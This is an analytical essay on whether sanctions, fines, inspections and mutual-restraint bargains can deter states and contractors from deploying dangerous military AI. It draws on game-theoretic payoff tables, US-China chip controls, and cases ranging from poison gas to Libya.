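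China has leverage of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electric motors, fighter aircraft and missiles. That October Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed on a truce in which China suspended its newest restrictions and the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The truce put no limits on AI. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their joint declaration on nuclear launch later that year was a political statement without inspections. Trade pressure can evidently get both countries to negotiate, but sanctions have worked best against small, dependent countries, whereas China and the United States can each hurt the other.

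### How AI differs from older weapons

| What helped or hindered in earlier cases | Large AI models | Small targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers control an essential input, as with nuclear fuel technology | Yes, advanced chips | No |
| Inspectors can count the objects, as with Ukraine's warheads | Chips, but not copies of a model | No |
| Hidden work leaves physical traces, as with uranium in Iraq | Electricity use and heat | Very few |
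| Civilian and military work look alike, as with biological research | Yes | Often |
| Giving up the weapon is hard to reverse, as in Ukraine | No, if anyone keeps a copy | No |
| The weapon has lost much of its military appeal, as with poison gas | No | No |

Large models resemble nuclear weapons more than small models do, because they need scarce equipment in big buildings. An agreement about data centres could therefore borrow much from the IAEA, including the right to visit undeclared sites. But it would risk repeating the mistake of the Agreed Framework if it rewarded China or any other state for what happened in data centres and did not cover software that an army could develop elsewhere.

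Poison gas was also unusually easy to give up. Modern armies can protect their soldiers against it, the wind can blow it back, and most armies had better weapons by the time the convention came into force. Armies want AI because it makes their other weapons work better, so a buyer would have to pay them more to give it up. The buyer also could never be sure that they had. Ukraine's warheads were taken away by train, but an army that surrendered its targeting software could keep a copy on a hard drive. Payments would therefore have to continue for as long as inspections did.

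## The argument that states cannot be deterred this way, and the replies

Sanctions have worked best when they were used to demand something a government could grant without serious harm to itself, such as the release of a political prisoner. But sceptics argue that no economic threat will make a state give up military AI. Their argument has four premises.

1. A state controls the people who would enforce a penalty against it, or is beyond their reach.
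2. It values military advantage and survival above economic loss.
3. Secrecy makes detection unlikely, or too late to matter.
4. After a catastrophe, punishment cannot undo the harm.

These premises come from different writers, few of whom hold all four. In the earlier test, p × S > B, the first premise implies a lower chance of enforcement, the second a higher B, and the third lower chances of detection and attribution. The fourth is about timing. Because the chances multiply, a single premise can be enough to make the sceptic's case.

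### Who could punish a state?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) states the first premise, which is that there is "no external actor to force compliance" when a state breaks an arms control agreement. Other states therefore generally rely on reciprocity, meaning they stop complying too. That threat is useless against the mid-sized state, because nobody wants to answer one massacre with another. Other governments would have to volunteer to punish it, and Roberts observes that they may not if the violation doesn't endanger them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

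Even supporters of bounties concede part of this premise. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* predicts that some countries will welcome risky AI projects for strategic advantage. It proposes a treaty or, failing that, a coalition or a single superpower that would fine foreigners who do business with its citizens. A superpower could probably reach the mid-sized state's supplier this way, but there would be nobody to fine the superpower itself.

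The best reply is that a state is made up of many actors, including officials who want promotion, agencies that want bigger budgets and suppliers that want contracts. The Pentagon evidently thinks its units respond to money. According to Sullivan, its AI strategy requires a funding review for exercises and experiments that fail to "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Officials could use the same approach to cut the budgets of units that skip tests.

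But somebody inside the state has to want to use that power. The Pentagon currently uses its budget threat to push units to adopt AI faster. In the mid-sized state, only the foreign supplier is independent of the government.

### Can money outweigh military advantage?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the second premise in its purest form. It measures a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

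where ψ is a number above zero that represents the strength of the rivalry. Suppose that ψ is 1 and that each of two states can add 10 units of capability by neglecting safety. If both do so, neither is more secure than before, but a state that abstains alone ends up 10 units worse off. Money does not appear in the formula, and neither do civilian deaths, so a fine could not change the result.

No real government is that single-minded, but Sullivan explains why armies may come close. In health care, many AI tools exist but doctors adopt them slowly, partly because they may be liable if an unproven tool harms a patient. A hospital that recruited companies to try untested devices on its patients would soon lose its licence. Most of this feedback is weak in an army, and some of it encourages faster adoption instead. Commanders fear that an enemy will use the technology first, outsiders bear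 much of the harm from mistakes, and a unit that waits may lose funding. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme invites foreign companies to try their weapons in combat, and the head of the agency behind it advertises that they don't have to wait months for testing permits.

One reply is that unsafe AI also harms the army that uses it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that lowering safety standards to win a race could leave the United States weaker, because enemies can exploit flaws in AI models and unreliable models lead to tactical and strategic mistakes. A targeting system that an enemy can fool adds less capability than its buyer thinks. But this gives the mid-sized state no reason to remove the setting that marks every adult man as a combatant, because that setting does what its army wants.

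Another reply is that the penalty can itself be military. A government that won't trade an advantage for money may hesitate to risk losing its supply of chips, weapons or software updates. After Iran's revolution in 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters, and much of the fleet was soon unable to fly. The cutoff worked by denying Iran the use of the aircraft, not by changing its government's mind. Such measures are less reliable as threats. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 F-35 fighters, but it took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles despite the threat of losing them, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019.

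A large country can also work to end its dependence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China began building its own AI supply chain long before the American restrictions on chip sales, and that its government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. A threat to cut off supplies may speed up such efforts, in which case the threat can be used only once.

### Secrecy and late detection

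Sullivan also supports the third premise. Classification keeps outside experts from the data they would need to evaluate military AI, and the Pentagon's AI strategy has classified annexes. An army may not know the truth either. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Analysts tend to see what they expect, and institutions reward them for reporting success.

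For the major power, detection could also come too late, because no investigation can establish responsibility within minutes. American and Chinese security experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

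Denial avoids part of this problem, unless the state can write the software itself or adapt a model that anyone can download.

The other remedy is inspection, which is difficult for reasons more political than technical. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that agreements are easiest when inspectors can readily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't woven into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Drawing on this work, Katzke and Futerman conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all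 cognitive tasks, because such a project would need huge data centres that satellites can see.

An automated launch order has no civilian use, so it passes the first of these tests, but it fails the second badly because it would be inside a nuclear power's most secret system.

### Punishment after a catastrophe

The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't show that states can't be deterred. Punishment doesn't undo a murder either, and a threat works, if it works at all, because people believe it beforehand. The sceptic has to show that nobody could carry out the threat after a catastrophe, or that the threat would add nothing to what the state already stood to lose. Both claims are plausible for a nuclear war.

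The reply is to penalize preparation and near misses, and Gabriel Weil's case for near-miss damages starts from the same problem. California already has a law of this kind for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the duty to report incidents is narrow, and LawAI thinks the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside it. Reporting near misses is mostly voluntary even for these companies, and the law doesn't apply to armies.

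States could also act against a rival's preparations without any law. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states have strong reasons to threaten sabotage against a rival's superintelligence project before it gives the rival overwhelming power. Unlike a data centre, a few lines of launch code in a bunker are not a visible target, and a cyberattack meant to disable them could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

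### Why rivals race

A government may adopt a technology it fears because it expects its rivals to adopt it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating with their country's main rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister would like both sides to accept a limit that each can verify, but the minister's country would gain most by pressing ahead while the rival keeps to the limit.

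This is a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Li Gan gives illustrative numbers for a similar one, in which two countries consider pausing the development of advanced AI (Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*). The same numbers can equally describe two states deciding whether to deploy a dangerous weapon. The first number in each cell is what state A gets.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
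| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A deploys | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 2.5 to each, to mutual deployment, worth 1.0. But A does better by deploying whatever B does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if B holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if B deploys. The same is true for B, so without a verifiable agreement, both deploy.

Now suppose that they agree to hold back, and let d be the chance that each would detect the other's secret deployment in time to respond by deploying as well. A cheater gets 1.0 if the other side responds and 3.2 if it doesn't, so cheating stops paying when

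(1 − d) × 3.2 + d × 1.0 < 2.5.

This holds when d is above 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Deterrence between rivals therefore doesn't require near-perfect inspection. But Gan also points out that 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed at this threshold. That may be acceptable if the main aim is to make cheating unattractive, but it is much less reassuring if one leader who misjudges the odds could start a war.

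A sanction on a cheater who is caught, or a reward that the cheater then forfeits, lowers the threshold. If X is the value of either, the condition becomes

d × (2.2 + X) > 0.7.

If d is only 10%, X must exceed 4.8, nearly twice what mutual restraint is worth to each state. A reward that depends on proof of restraint can be far smaller, since anything above 0.7 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did. But proving restraint means proving that no secret deployment exists, which is the hardest thing for inspectors to establish.

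The threat to respond also has to be believable. It is in Gan's example, because a state that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by deploying and 0.6 by waiting. If monitoring lowers a state's payoff by more than 1.5, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual deployment, that state will prefer to race.

Deterrence also gets harder the longer a pause lasts, because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing and a secret project can make faster progress. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated two years later. Detection has to become faster and therefore more expensive, and after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth its cost. Closer rivals have even less time. Software for launching missiles could be an even harder case, because an army that had written it in advance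 might install it in an afternoon.

Verification can help by limiting the lead a cheater could build, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues. But verification doesn't remove the danger of mutual suspicion. In Gan's model, both sides may race even when a stable agreement is possible, because each expects the other to cheat.

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a different game. Racing could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people at home the power to overthrow democracy, so a well-informed state would rather hold back as long as its rival did. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last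 two numbers, but this is the order their argument needs.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

which means when q is above one in nine. Inspectors then only have to give each side modest confidence in the other.

Whether automated nuclear launch is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what the generals believe. If they think that automating when their rival does not would only make an accidental war more likely, they want their rival to hold back too and have no reason to cheat. If they think it would make their threats more effective, they face the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's table. Evidence about how often warning software fails could change which view they hold, and may do more to prevent automation than a larger penalty would.

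### Why threats need reassurance

A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if complying would avert the punishment. Suppose sanctions cost the mid-sized state $100 billion, and its government thinks there is a 60% chance they will continue even if it ends the siege. Ending the siege then saves it only $40 billion on average.

Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, which introduces a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, reports that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. Pauly argues that they often fail because the target expects to be punished whether or not it complies. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, steps that make a threat more severe and believable also make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. Libya is one of Pauly's cases. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons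 programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

The same problem affects American restrictions on chips. LawAI argues that the more China expects the United States to hold back Chinese AI permanently, the less reason China has to accept limits on AI. It proposes offering China equal access to chips in return for mutual limits. American officials who see the restrictions as a way to stay ahead permanently would find this very hard to accept.

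*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how a powerful state could make its promises believable, using the example of an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival with very advanced AI. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a leader for deceiving an enemy. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from seeming harmless. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about a deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise. In Gan's example, a deposit worth more than 0.7 would be enough if every violation were detected.

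Patell and Guest admit that the advantage from very powerful AI could be worth more than any deposit, and that the next government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. Their method works best when the other side is only moderately worried, because a small increase in its confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack.

Recent diplomacy has produced mostly statements. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Such a statement is very easy to make, so it is weak evidence that either country would keep to it. The Council on Foreign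 Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* expresses doubt that China would make and keep robust commitments on AI safety at all.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line on AI risk that American officials announced before a summit in September. The line is more modest but may be more useful, because it could help a government explain a false alarm in the few minutes available, even to a rival that doesn't trust its long-term promises.

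### When incentives backfire

Penalties for near misses give people a reason to hide them. Suppose a supplier owes $1 billion for a near miss it reports, and $3 billion for one it hides and somebody else discovers. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding costs $600 million on average, so it keeps quiet. The penalty for hiding would have to exceed $5 billion to make reporting cheaper.

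Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for those who do, to encourage honesty. Armies and their suppliers could have a similar arrangement, but it conflicts with the proposal to charge companies for near misses. A reasonable compromise would be to forgive honest mistakes that are reported promptly and keep the heavy penalties for concealment, skipped tests and known faults that the supplier left in place.

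Financial penalties can also change how people see a rule. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents apparently began to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. Becker's formula can't represent this change because B doesn't depend on the fine.

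Governments can also replace a ban with a fee. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain restricted AI chips in China, in return for export licences (RANE (2025)). Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the levy does nothing to address US security concerns. A chip is just as useful to the Chinese army after Nvidia has paid. The levy also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, and four months later the government allowed sales of a much more powerful chip for 25%.

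The law should therefore keep an outright ban on the setting that marks every adult man as a combatant, and use money only to help enforce the ban, for instance by paying informants or excluding the supplier from all future contracts.

### The three cases

The sceptical argument fails for the contractor that skipped its desert trials. The contractor doesn't control the courts, it exists to make money, several of its engineers know what happened, and it can be penalised for the false certificate long before a drone hits anyone. The weak point is that the army can waive the trials or cover the contractor's losses. Economic incentives should be the main deterrent here, with prosecution for fraud held in reserve for the manager who signed the certificate.

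The argument is largely right about the mid-sized state's government but wrong about its supplier. Sanctions and arrest warrants are unlikely to stop the government once the siege has begun. Criminal penalties may work slightly better against individual officers, who could lose power one day and can't pass a prison sentence on to taxpayers. But these penalties could also prolong the war, because a leader who expects to be arrested after losing has a reason to keep fighting.

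The supplier's managers are subject to another country's laws, so criminal and economic penalties can both deter them. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes, because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas. The sentence came 17 years after the end of the war in which Iraq used the gas, too late for the victims, but other traders could see that they might go to prison for a customer's crimes. For AI, the best time to act is before delivery, when the supplier can still refuse. A refusal will protect the city only if the state can't get similar software elsewhere.

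The sceptic's case is strongest for major powers. A major power can veto sanctions at the UN Security Council, make or buy what it needs, and hide its launch software. The risk of its own destruction hasn't deterred it from automating launch, and fines would add almost nothing to that risk. Criminal penalties do no better, since no foreign court could realistically arrest its generals while they held office, so the failure of economic incentives here is no argument for relying on prosecution. In a democracy, the legislature could still cut off funding or make automated launch a crime under domestic law, if it knew about the programme.

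Mutual restraint is the remaining option, and the conditions for it are poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. It nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than agreements on other uses of AI or on nuclear weapons in general. Each nuclear power is itself safer if its rivals' warning software doesn't make mistakes.
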